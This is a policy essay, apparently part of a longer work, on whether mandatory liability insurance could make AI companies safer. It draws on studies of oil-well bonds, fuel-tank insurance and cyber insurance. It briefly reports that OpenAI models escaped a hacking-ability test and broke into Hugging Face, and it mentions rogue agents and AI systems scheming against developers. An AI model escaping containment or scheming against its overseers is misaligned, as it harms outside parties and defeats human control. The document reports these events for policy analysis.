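Cohen and Dehejia also looked for moral hazard. They found that compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. They estimated that each one-point fall in that share increased traffic deaths by about 2%, because drivers became less careful once they were insured.

That estimate is uncertain, because Cohen and Dehejia found no clear effect of the compulsory insurance laws when they compared deaths directly. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, which could have offset the carelessness of the newly insured. Their 2% figure assumes that the laws affected deaths only through the people who bought insurance. They think any error from this assumption makes the estimate too low.

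The required amount of cover may matter too. *On the Road Again* examined American states from 1982 to 2006 and found that higher compulsory minimums were associated with higher death rates. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with moral hazard.

Traditional car insurers knew a driver's age, address and past accidents, but not how often he checked his mirrors, so they could not lower his premium when he started to drive more carefully. The two strongest studies of mandatory insurance for companies looked at risks that insurers could judge more easily.

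### Small oil companies in Texas

An abandoned oil well can leak methane and contaminate water with benzene and arsenic. If the company that drilled it has gone bankrupt, it becomes an orphan well, and the state may have to pay to plug it. A company with few assets therefore has little reason to spend money on avoiding spills or to save for cleanup.

In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas companies to hold a bond, a guarantee that an insurer will pay the state up to a fixed amount if the company doesn't. Insurers base the bond's price on a company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to *Risky business*, a 2019 summary by the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the law to test whether the protection of bankruptcy had made companies careless.

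Each company had to get its bond when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and companies could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies that already had a bond with that of similar companies that did not need one yet. The smallest 80% of companies cut their production by about 5% once they had to hold a bond.

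Some companies left the industry. The online appendix to Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* shows that about 28% of the smallest fifth of companies left in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

The environmental improvements were large:

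- Companies leaving the industry had been orphaning about 16 wells a month in total. Afterwards they orphaned about three.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Small companies accounted for the improvement, and large ones barely changed.
- Blowouts, which are uncontrolled eruptions from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

Boomhower had weaker comparison groups for these results than for production, because he mostly compared Texas before and after the law. As a check, he also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana. This barely changed the estimated fall in the share of departing companies that left orphan wells, but it reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%, with a margin of error from a few per cent to nearly 100%. He also listed every other rule the regulator changed in 2001 and 2002, and found that most were procedural, such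 as allowing companies to apply for permits electronically.

The difference between small and large companies is the best reason to think that the bonds caused the improvement. A change in oil prices or technology would probably have affected both, but the improvement was mainly among companies that might go bankrupt, as expected from a rule that makes companies pay for damage they could otherwise avoid paying for.

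Texas requires oil and gas companies to post bonds, but wells are still being orphaned faster than the state can plug them, according to the head of the state regulator in The Texas Tribune's *Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells* (2025). One reason may be that the bonds are too small. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, a company with 100 or more wells needs a bond of only $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, while plugging a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000.

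Such small bonds probably made so much difference partly because a company with a bad record or weak finances had to persuade an insurer to back it before it could renew its licence. A similar rule for AI deployers might keep out the most reckless start-ups even if the required cover were far too small to compensate the victims of a serious accident. It would also move business to larger companies, including some from small companies that had done nothing wrong.

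### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Most petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks. Steel tanks corrode, and a leak can poison the local water supply. In 1988, federal rules began requiring owners to show they could pay for a leak, either by buying at least $1 million of insurance or by joining a state fund with similar cover.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds. An owner typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, and a tax on petrol covered most of the cost. The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds could not pay their claims. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund open, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

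Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for an old single-walled one. Another refused to cover a set of bare steel tanks from 1975 that had no protection against corrosion.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the switch, using averages for each year.

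| State | Cover after July 1995 | Leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | Public fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | Public fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to protect or replace old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that this extra decline amounted to more than 3,000 leaks prevented over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

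Unusually, the owners in the study did not choose between the two kinds of insurance. In most markets, careless people are keener to buy insurance, so it is hard to tell whether insurance makes people careless or attracts those who already are. In these states, almost every owner used the public fund while it was available, because it was so cheap, and had to buy private insurance afterwards.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from sites that stayed open throughout, where owners got rid of old tanks faster than owners in the other two states. The rest came from sites that eventually closed. These had been especially prone to leaks, and Michigan's owners shut them sooner, although the state did not close a larger share of its sites than Illinois did. The savings on premiums alone could justify replacing tanks early. A station with three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300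 in premiums by replacing them a year early, while the earlier spending would typically cost it about $2,700.

The study's main weakness is that only one state made the switch, and it had started with older tanks and more leaks. Yin and colleagues assumed that without private insurance Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by as many percentage points as Illinois's. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the number of leaks prevented drops to about 2,000, which would still be a large benefit. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks to avoid higher premiums. The researchers doubt this, because hiding a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and made the site hard to sell. They wanted others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

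The Michigan study compares one kind of cover with another, and in all three states someone other than the owner would pay most of the cost of a leak. It therefore tests the effect of pricing more than the effect of insurance. It doesn't show whether uninsured owners who were liable for their own leaks would have been more careful. Many probably wouldn't have been, since a bad leak could cost more than a small station was worth. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) makes this argument about fines too, because small firms can escape them by going bankrupt.

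### How accurate does a premium have to be?

In the running example, a firm can spend $2 million to cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%. If the firm must buy full cover, whether it takes this precaution depends on how much the insurer lowers its premium for doing so.

| Pricing | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Total cost without it | Total cost with it | Firm's choice |
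|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $10m | $5m | $10m | $7m | Spends $2m |
| Flat | $10m | $10m | $10m | $12m | Spends nothing |
| Small discount | $10m | $9m | $10m | $11m | Spends nothing |
| Moderate discount | $10m | $7m | $10m | $9m | Spends $2m |

A flat premium, like the fee that Illinois charged its tank owners, removes the firm's reason to take the precaution. The insurer can restore that reason without pricing the risk very accurately, because any discount larger than the precaution's $2 million cost is enough. The precaution reduces expected harm by $5 million, so a discount of just half that amount will still make the firm act.

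The insurer has to know which firms have taken the precaution. It can easily check a fuel tank's age and material. But suppose an AI developer can earn a $3 million discount with a $100,000 safety certificate that doesn't reduce the risk. The developer will buy the certificate and skip the precaution. The insurer will then collect $7 million for a risk that costs $10 million on average, so it has good reason to find out that the certificate is worthless. But with a 10% chance of an accident, it might insure ten launches before the first claim, and by then the technology could be quite different.

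Cristian Trout argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that even crude premiums can help. An insurer that knows only a company's size and how widely it deploys its models can still charge more as the company does more, which discourages excessive activity. In the example, a flat premium of $10 million per launch would stop the firm from making the launch worth only $4 million. But it would also stop a launch worth $8 million, even though that launch would benefit society if the firm took the precaution. Crude pricing can slow an industry down, but it does little to help careful companies grow faster than careless ones.

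### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. They draw on cyber insurance, the closest existing market to AI insurance, which covers losses from events such as data breaches and attacks that shut down a company's computers.

For years, the insurers tried to measure how well their customers protected themselves by using long annual questionnaires. A company could misjudge or overstate its own security, and even an accurate answer could be out of date within months. Past claims were also a poor guide, because criminals change their methods when companies learn to stop the old ones. Corrosion doesn't change in response to protection, so a tank that resisted it one year would very likely resist it the next.

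Insurers also found that they could cut their losses without improving their customers' security. A liability insurer pays when its customer owes damages, so a good legal defence can save it as much money as good security can. After a cyberattack, insurers sometimes provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This strengthened the company's legal defence but left it knowing less about how to prevent another attack. Schwarcz and Wolff studied this problem with Daniel Woods in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022).

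In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have started to learn. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the large cloud companies that already hold much of the relevant data. They have also agreed on some protections that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Insurers have kept claims low enough for the business to be profitable.

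Requiring these protections seems like progress. Insurers' profits are weaker evidence of progress, because an insurer can also make money by raising its prices or covering less. To know whether cyber insurance prevents attacks, we would need a study like the Michigan one, comparing similar companies that differ only in how their insurer treats them.

The same difficulties could arise in AI. Developers know much more about their models than insurers do, the models change faster than most corporate networks, and there is no long record of large claims. Trout thinks the lack of claims data is overrated as a problem, since every new risk lacks data at first and an insurer can test an AI model cheaply by trying to make it misbehave. He worries more about how fast the models change. He expects fewer intelligent opponents than in cyber insurance, provided that AI systems don't scheme against their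 developers. But people who misuse AI models also adapt, so an insurer that covers developers against liability for cyberattacks or fraud would face much the same opponents as cyber insurers do.

Lawyers could be an even greater problem in AI. If an insurer advised a developer not to investigate a dangerous capability because the results might help a future claimant, that advice would strengthen the incentive to stay ignorant of risks that worries Ramakrishnan. Trout proposes laws requiring companies to disclose incidents and safeguards, combined with strict liability, which doesn't depend on negligence. Strict liability would leave lawyers fewer arguments to win, so insurers would have more reason to spend money on prevention.

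### Are insurers private regulators?

The disagreement about cyber insurance is part of an older debate. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers do much of what governments and courts do. Insurers decide which safety measures are worthwhile and monitor whether people take them, as regulators do, and they investigate accidents and work out who caused them, as courts do. Supporters of this view add that insurers have reason to do this well, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk.

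Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They collected cases in which insurers had failed to control moral hazard, charged too little to win customers, or failed to cooperate on safety. Some insurers had encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, so the disagreement is about how often and under what conditions it does.

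Supporters have many historical examples. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build with brick. Property insurers later paid for safety standards for electrical equipment, and car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for airbags. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

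These examples show what insurers can do, but not how much of the improvement they caused. Machines, roads and medicine were also getting better, and governments were passing safety laws. The Texas and Michigan studies are more persuasive because they include companies that did not face the new insurance rules.

Trout has tried to explain why the record is so mixed. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several start-ups competing in AI insurance, which would benefit if more companies had to buy it. He did the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it. He first asks whether companies would be too careless without insurance, because an insurer can't improve on incentives that are already right. He then asks whether the insurer has the means and the motive to correct bad incentives.

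How much liability improves safety depends largely on who gets hurt. Trout's review of research on product accidents found that more liability sometimes had little effect on safety, since customers can already punish a manufacturer by buying another brand. He therefore expects insurance to help most with accidents that harm people who aren't customers, particularly if the accidents are large and rare, because companies tend to neglect dangers they have never experienced.

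The type of policyholder also matters. A small oil company that could escape its debts through bankruptcy had much more room to improve than a large one with money and a reputation to lose. Trout thinks the leading AI developers also have room to improve, because they are racing each other and are overconfident.

The second step starts with the type of risk. Fuel tanks are about the easiest case for an insurer because they are alike, corrode slowly, and show signs of age. Cyber risk is harder because it changes constantly and depends on what employees do every day. If the insurer covers liability, it also matters whether court outcomes depend on how safe the firm was or how good its lawyer is.

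An insurer's motives also depend on who owns it. Very large companies such as Google and Microsoft can insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that exists to insure its parent. A captive is unlikely to refuse its parent's business or force it to delay a product, whereas an independent insurer can do both. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Each member would pay for the others' accidents, so all would have reason to object if one became reckless.

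Market structure affects how much insurers will spend on prevention. Suppose research costing $2 million would reduce accident claims across an industry by $5 million. If ten insurers have equal shares of the market, each gains only $500,000 from the research, so none will pay for it alone. An insurer with half the market gains $2.5 million, so it will pay. Insurers representing about 80% of the American car insurance market funded crash testing together, which helps explain its success. Competition can also discourage insurers from demanding expensive precautions, because they can lose customers to insurers that ask for less.

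Trout concludes that a competitive insurance market would probably do little to prevent AI catastrophes. He thinks the best chance is a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, which might require a legal mandate. He says even sceptics such as Schwarcz and Wolff agree that this kind of dedicated body can work.

Trout's argument goes furthest beyond the evidence when he applies it to catastrophes. The good studies all concern fairly common accidents of moderate size. A leaking fuel tank cost about $125,000 to clean up, and Michigan had more than 600 leaks a year even after the switch to private insurance, so insurers could quickly learn which tanks were dangerous and correct their prices. An insurer of AI catastrophes might go decades without a claim, and without learning whether its premiums were ten times too low. Trout thinks insurers do their best work on rare disasters,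 because they can't rely on past claims and have to study the risk and inspect their customers instead. His main example is nuclear power, but a strong public regulator was also inspecting those plants.

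## Will insurers cover AI companies, and what should a mandate require?

Insurers already pay for some of the everyday losses that AI causes, often under policies that don't mention AI. They offer much less cover for catastrophes. In 2026 the highest limits on policies designed for AI were about $50 million, and the most cover reported for a leading developer was $300 million. If a law required billions of dollars of cover, someone would probably have to set up a new insurer to provide it.

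### Policies that don't mention AI

Most companies that sell AI hold several kinds of liability insurance. Trout lists three that might pay for harm an AI system causes. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes in technical work, such as an AI agent writing faulty code or giving a customer wrong information. Commercial general liability insurance covers physical injury and property damage, so it might pay if an agent built into a machine hurt someone. A cyber policy might pay if an agent made a data breach worse, though this would be unusual.

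Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, and in 2025 brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far. But a customer can't be sure of being covered until a court decides. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed addictive social media products, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many of the suits against AI developers also allege negligent design.

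AI agents make it even less clear what policies cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Security experts who studied the incident advised companies to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. The same month, a group including insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover that nobody had priced. An insurer that charges nothing for a risk can't offer a discount for reducing it, so silent cover creates moral hazard without the benefits of insurance.

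Silent cover is unlikely to help much in a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error. With a limit of $5 million per claim, a company that faces 50 lawsuits over one data breach gets $5 million in total.

### What the new exclusions remove

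Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO began offering three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) gives Verisk's description of them in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

| Form | Type of cover | Harm it excludes if generative AI caused it |
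|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The first and third forms remove cover that would otherwise be fairly easy to get. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight common types of policy. Cover was available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in another nine. Most AI losses may still be insured, since a loss needs only one policy to cover it. The risks that insurers covered included physical injury and property damage, the harms for which victims can most easily sue.

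More than 60 insurance groups have applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions, mostly the ISO forms. By April 2026, regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Some insurers wrote broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects other insurers to adopt theirs soon. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. Nobody has published a count of how many policies now contain an exclusion.

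An insurance exclusion gives a developer more reason to prevent accidents if it can afford to pay for them itself. A start-up with $2 million has little more to lose than before, but its victims lose their best chance of compensation. CSIS is more concerned that exclusions will stop businesses from adopting AI, because many customers refuse to deal with an uninsured supplier.

### Policies designed for AI

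A few insurers have started to sell the cover that others are withdrawing. CSIS describes several of the products.

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed standard | Not published | Insurer and customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations | $25 million | Not published |
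| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium and large businesses that use generative AI | Not published | Not published |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents | $50 million | Certification under the company's own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Not published | Customer must develop or deploy its own model |

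AIUC, where Trout works, comes closest to what supporters of insurance hope for, because a customer has to pass safety tests to get cover and keep passing them. AXA XL's condition might leave out most small deployers. An insurer can examine a company's own model and how the company trained it, but most small deployers use a model built by someone else, such as ChatGPT, and know little about it.

OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025, but *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites a second person familiar with the policy who said the figure was much lower. According to Semafor, Anthropic had to use its own funds for part of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of copyright infringement. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure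 only their parent.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees paid in the previous twelve months. If a hospital pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and a faulty model costs the hospital $10 million, it can recover at most $200,000. The cap doesn't bind patients. The leading developers also protect customers against copyright claims, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that some of its promises to cover other companies' losses have no upper limit. But most other losses fall on deployers, who often have less money than the developer and more trouble finding insurance.

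### Why large losses are hard to insure

Insurers call a risk uninsurable if the possible loss is too large, too correlated or too uncertain for private companies to cover. Many judge this by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association found that generative AI failed three of the criteria and raised serious problems on five more. Two of the three it failed concern the size of the largest possible loss and how little insurers know about their customers' use of AI.

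Insurers also have few past claims to learn from. CSIS treats three losses as examples of one kind of failure, in which AI generates false content: the C$812 that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's bad advice, the $25 million that criminals stole from the engineering firm Arup using a deepfake, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. They seem more like three different risks (a mistake, a fraud and a copyright dispute), which would leave an insurer with even less evidence about each.

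The limited evidence available can quickly go out of date. An executive at the broker Aon, quoted in Insurance Times, pointed out that insurers price cyber risk from past claims and sell twelve-month policies. According to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from over two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Insurers also can't test some of the models responsible for such changes. Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to vetted customers because it was so good at finding flaws, which meant that people trying to estimate the risk couldn't use it either.

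The hardest problem is that one fault can lead to claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $25 million limit and a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $250 million. If the accidents are unrelated, it will get more than 20 claims in fewer than two years out of a thousand, so $500 million is almost always enough to cover the year's claims.

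Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects them all. The average cost is still $250 million a year. But when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $25 billion, which is a hundred years of average claims. Selling more policies makes this worse, because every new customer adds to the same payout.

### How much could insurers pay?

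Trout estimates that insurers could provide at most about $20 billion of cover for one company, based on industries that have bought liability cover for decades. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions. Some companies combine several policies, but he found no sign that any company's total exceeded $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers hold about $1.1 trillion to back all their policies, including those for homes and cars, so $20 billion for one AI company would be a lot to risk.

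AI developers can't get anything close to that today. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expected a few of them to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10% of the limit. Technology companies usually pay 0.3 to 3% for errors and omissions cover. He expected no insurer to offer much more than $500 million.

Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Such warnings tend to be pessimistic,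 because companies list every serious risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, but this one is consistent with what insurers and brokers say.

Some experts think the shortage will be temporary. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialised market will grow, as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary losses, but cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

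### A broad mandate or a deep one?

A law could require AI companies to buy insurance even though the market is small, and the law would influence what insurers sell. Trout compares two versions of such a law.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophic risks |
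| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Insurers with a strong financial rating, but no pure captives |

Trout thinks the broad mandate would achieve little. Several insurers would compete to sell the policies, barely study the risk, and wait for claims before working out what to charge. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Google and Microsoft would use their captive insurers, which would do little to restrain them.

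Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have more to lose. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and the insurer could halve that chance by spending $5 million a year on research and inspections. This would reduce society's expected losses by $50 million a year. If the policy's limit were $100 million, the insurer would save only $500,000 a year in expected claims, so it would not spend the money. If the limit were $2 billion, it would save $10 million a year, which is more than the research and inspections would cost.

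However, no insurer now offers $2 billion of this cover, and if that didn't change, the mandate would stop the development of advanced AI. To avoid this, Trout would first encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. If they failed to agree, the government would force insurers to offer the cover through a joint underwriting association. He expects this to cost more and do less for safety than a mutual, whose members could lend it their engineers and would benefit whenever it prevented an accident.

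The developers could afford it. If the premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone. A premium that small relative to revenue might do little to change how developers act. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, because under a mandate a developer without it could not legally operate.

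A mutual might be reluctant to use that power. If five developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million, so they would have a reason to watch each other. But they also compete, and if most wanted to release models quickly, they could choose managers who would let them. They might also set conditions that suit themselves and keep out new competitors. A joint underwriting association would have less expertise but more independence.

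Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry might then avoid research into better safety methods, because a higher standard would make more of its customers liable. Trout therefore thinks a single insurer works best with strict liability, under which it pays for accidents regardless of industry practice.

Trout judges both mandates by how much harm they would prevent, and he seems too quick to dismiss the broad one. The Texas law that required small oil companies to hold bonds was broad and very shallow, yet wells polluted less afterwards, partly because insurers would not back the worst companies. A $100 million requirement could similarly reduce harm from small AI deployers, and many of their victims would be paid. It would do almost nothing about the leading developers, so addressing both groups would take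 two mandates.

### Should the required cover rise with a model's capabilities?

Weil proposed in 2024 that the required cover should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A law might, for example, require $100 million for an ordinary model, $2 billion for one that can break into company networks without expert help, and $20 billion for one that could help an untrained person make a pathogen. Developers would then have a reason to remove a dangerous capability before release, because removing it would reduce the cover they had to buy.

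Weil's later essay, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), is less specific about the amounts. It says that the government would set a minimum that varies "in different circumstances" and check that insurers could pay, and that neither task would require officials to judge which models are safe. This claim is hard to reconcile with his earlier proposal, which depends on testing for dangerous capabilities. Officials could instead use something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training, but that could set the minimum too low for a dangerous small model or too high for a harmless large one.

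A rising requirement would also reach the limits of the insurance market for the most dangerous models, where cover matters most. If nobody sold the $20 billion of cover required for the highest category, the law would in effect ban those models. Weil accepts that a company might have to slow down because it can't afford the premium, and sees this as the intended result. But his 2024 proposal let developers hold enough capital of their own instead of buying insurance. A company as rich as Anthropic could then release the most dangerous models without persuading any insurer to cover them, while smaller competitors could not. Trout would prevent this by not accepting a developer's own assets as a substitute for insurance.

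Weil now aims his mandate at what he calls the insurable layer, the harms that private money can pay for. He concedes that premiums would hardly reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns. For these risks, he wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he wants some direct government oversight. He also thinks many precautions would help with both insurable and extreme risks. Weak safeguards and poor containment, which let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face, could also contribute to a much worse accident.

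He is less worried about technology that changes every few months. Policies would cover a developer's whole business for a year, and the insurer would reconsider the price if the developer made a major change, such as training a more powerful model or releasing its weights. This would work only if the developer had to report such changes before making them, since nobody can withdraw published weights.

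### Insurers or auditors?

Someone has to examine developers' safety practices, and organisations other than insurers could do it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private organisations to set standards and certify developers that meet them. Several of these organisations would compete, so that governments could see which approach worked best. Developers that chose to take part would have to meet a higher standard of care than usual, and in return would not be liable in tort when customers misused their models.

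Ball argues that ordinary regulators would adapt too slowly. He proposes that the private bodies oversee companies instead of individual models, because developers update models often. These bodies could encourage work that only a developer can do, such as making safeguards harder to bypass and watching for illegal requests.

The protection from liability could weaken developers' incentive to go beyond the standard. Suppose a certified developer could spend another $2 million to prevent $5 million of expected harm from misuse. It would spend the money if it were liable, but with the protection it would have no financial reason to unless its certifier noticed the precaution and required it. This effect would be small if courts agreed with Google that developers shouldn't be liable for customers' misuse, but developers would then also have little reason to accept Ball's offer.

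The idea has spread quickly under the name of independent verification organisations. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that allows the state to license up to five of these organisations from July 2027. Their approval will count as evidence in court but won't fully protect a company. A bill in Ohio would give certified companies much stronger protection. A victim could overcome it only with strong evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk, so showing ordinary carelessness would not be enough. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

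Weil objects that developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities could shop around for a favourable credit rating, and the rating agencies competed for their business. He expects AI verifiers to become lenient in the same way. A government could revoke lenient verifiers' licences, but it would need enough expertise to recognise a bad assessment, and private verifiers were proposed because governments lack that expertise.

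Supporters often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for more than a century and now charges manufacturers for it. Weil points out that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, and that they lost money if it approved something dangerous. Today the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so manufacturers want a test that customers trust. But the victims of an AI cyberattack may have no dealings with the developer. Weil would therefore have insurers assess the risk, because they have to pay if they underestimate it.

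CSIS replies that the new laws already guard against this conflict of interest. Verifiers would need a public licence, and the Connecticut and Ohio measures forbid their staff to work for or own shares in the companies they check. (Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS report, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.) These rules would prevent the most obvious corruption but don't address Weil's main point, because a verifier whose staff own no shares still wants its customers to come back.

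CSIS's better reply is that insurers and verifiers can work together. An insurer that relies on a verifier's report still has its own money at risk. Insurers can also be too lenient, because developers would choose them as well and because an insurer that charges too little for a rare disaster may profit for years before it has to pay. Weil himself says that, for the most extreme risks, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

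The simplest way to combine verification with insurance is for the insurer to choose and pay the verifier. Weil mentions this possibility and thinks Congress could link the two by amending the FRONTIER Act. Having the insurer choose would prevent developers from picking a lenient verifier. This arrangement would work best for losses the insurer could pay, and the government would still need to check how verifiers examine larger risks.

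### Building a market before requiring one

CSIS wants the government to help the private market grow before considering a larger role. As well as licensed verifiers, it proposes a national database of AI incidents, which would give insurers some of the claims history they lack. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously, but companies in healthcare and critical infrastructure would have to report severe ones. The proposal is based on a reporting system that NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment.

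CSIS suggests that Congress could stop claimants from obtaining the reports on severe incidents for use in lawsuits. This would weaken the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan, which is for companies to stay ignorant of risks. But it could also keep the best evidence from victims. A compromise would protect the report but leave the company's underlying records open to the court.

CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, and to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyber risk starting in 2020. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but their customers would at least know that they needed other cover. CSIS would leave a federal backstop for the largest losses until last, partly because designing one sensibly requires better data.

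A database can record only past events, so it would reveal little about catastrophes. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes borrowing a method from the US government's terrorism insurance programme. Officials describe an imaginary attack, such as a bomb that destroys much of a port, and ask insurers to estimate what it would cost them. Officials could do the same for an AI model that shut down hospitals or helped someone release a pathogen.

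Such estimates would be rough, but Trout's case studies suggest they could still be useful. He found that insurers had priced nuclear accidents fairly well despite great uncertainty, because they knew such accidents could happen. But they had barely considered the possibility of the September 11 attacks or of business closures during a pandemic, and they suffered ruinous losses from both. After the attacks, they began to model terrorism and charge for it. An exercise with imaginary disasters would let insurers of AI companies begin modeling and pricing AI risks before the first real disaster.

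## Can courts charge for a catastrophe that has not happened?

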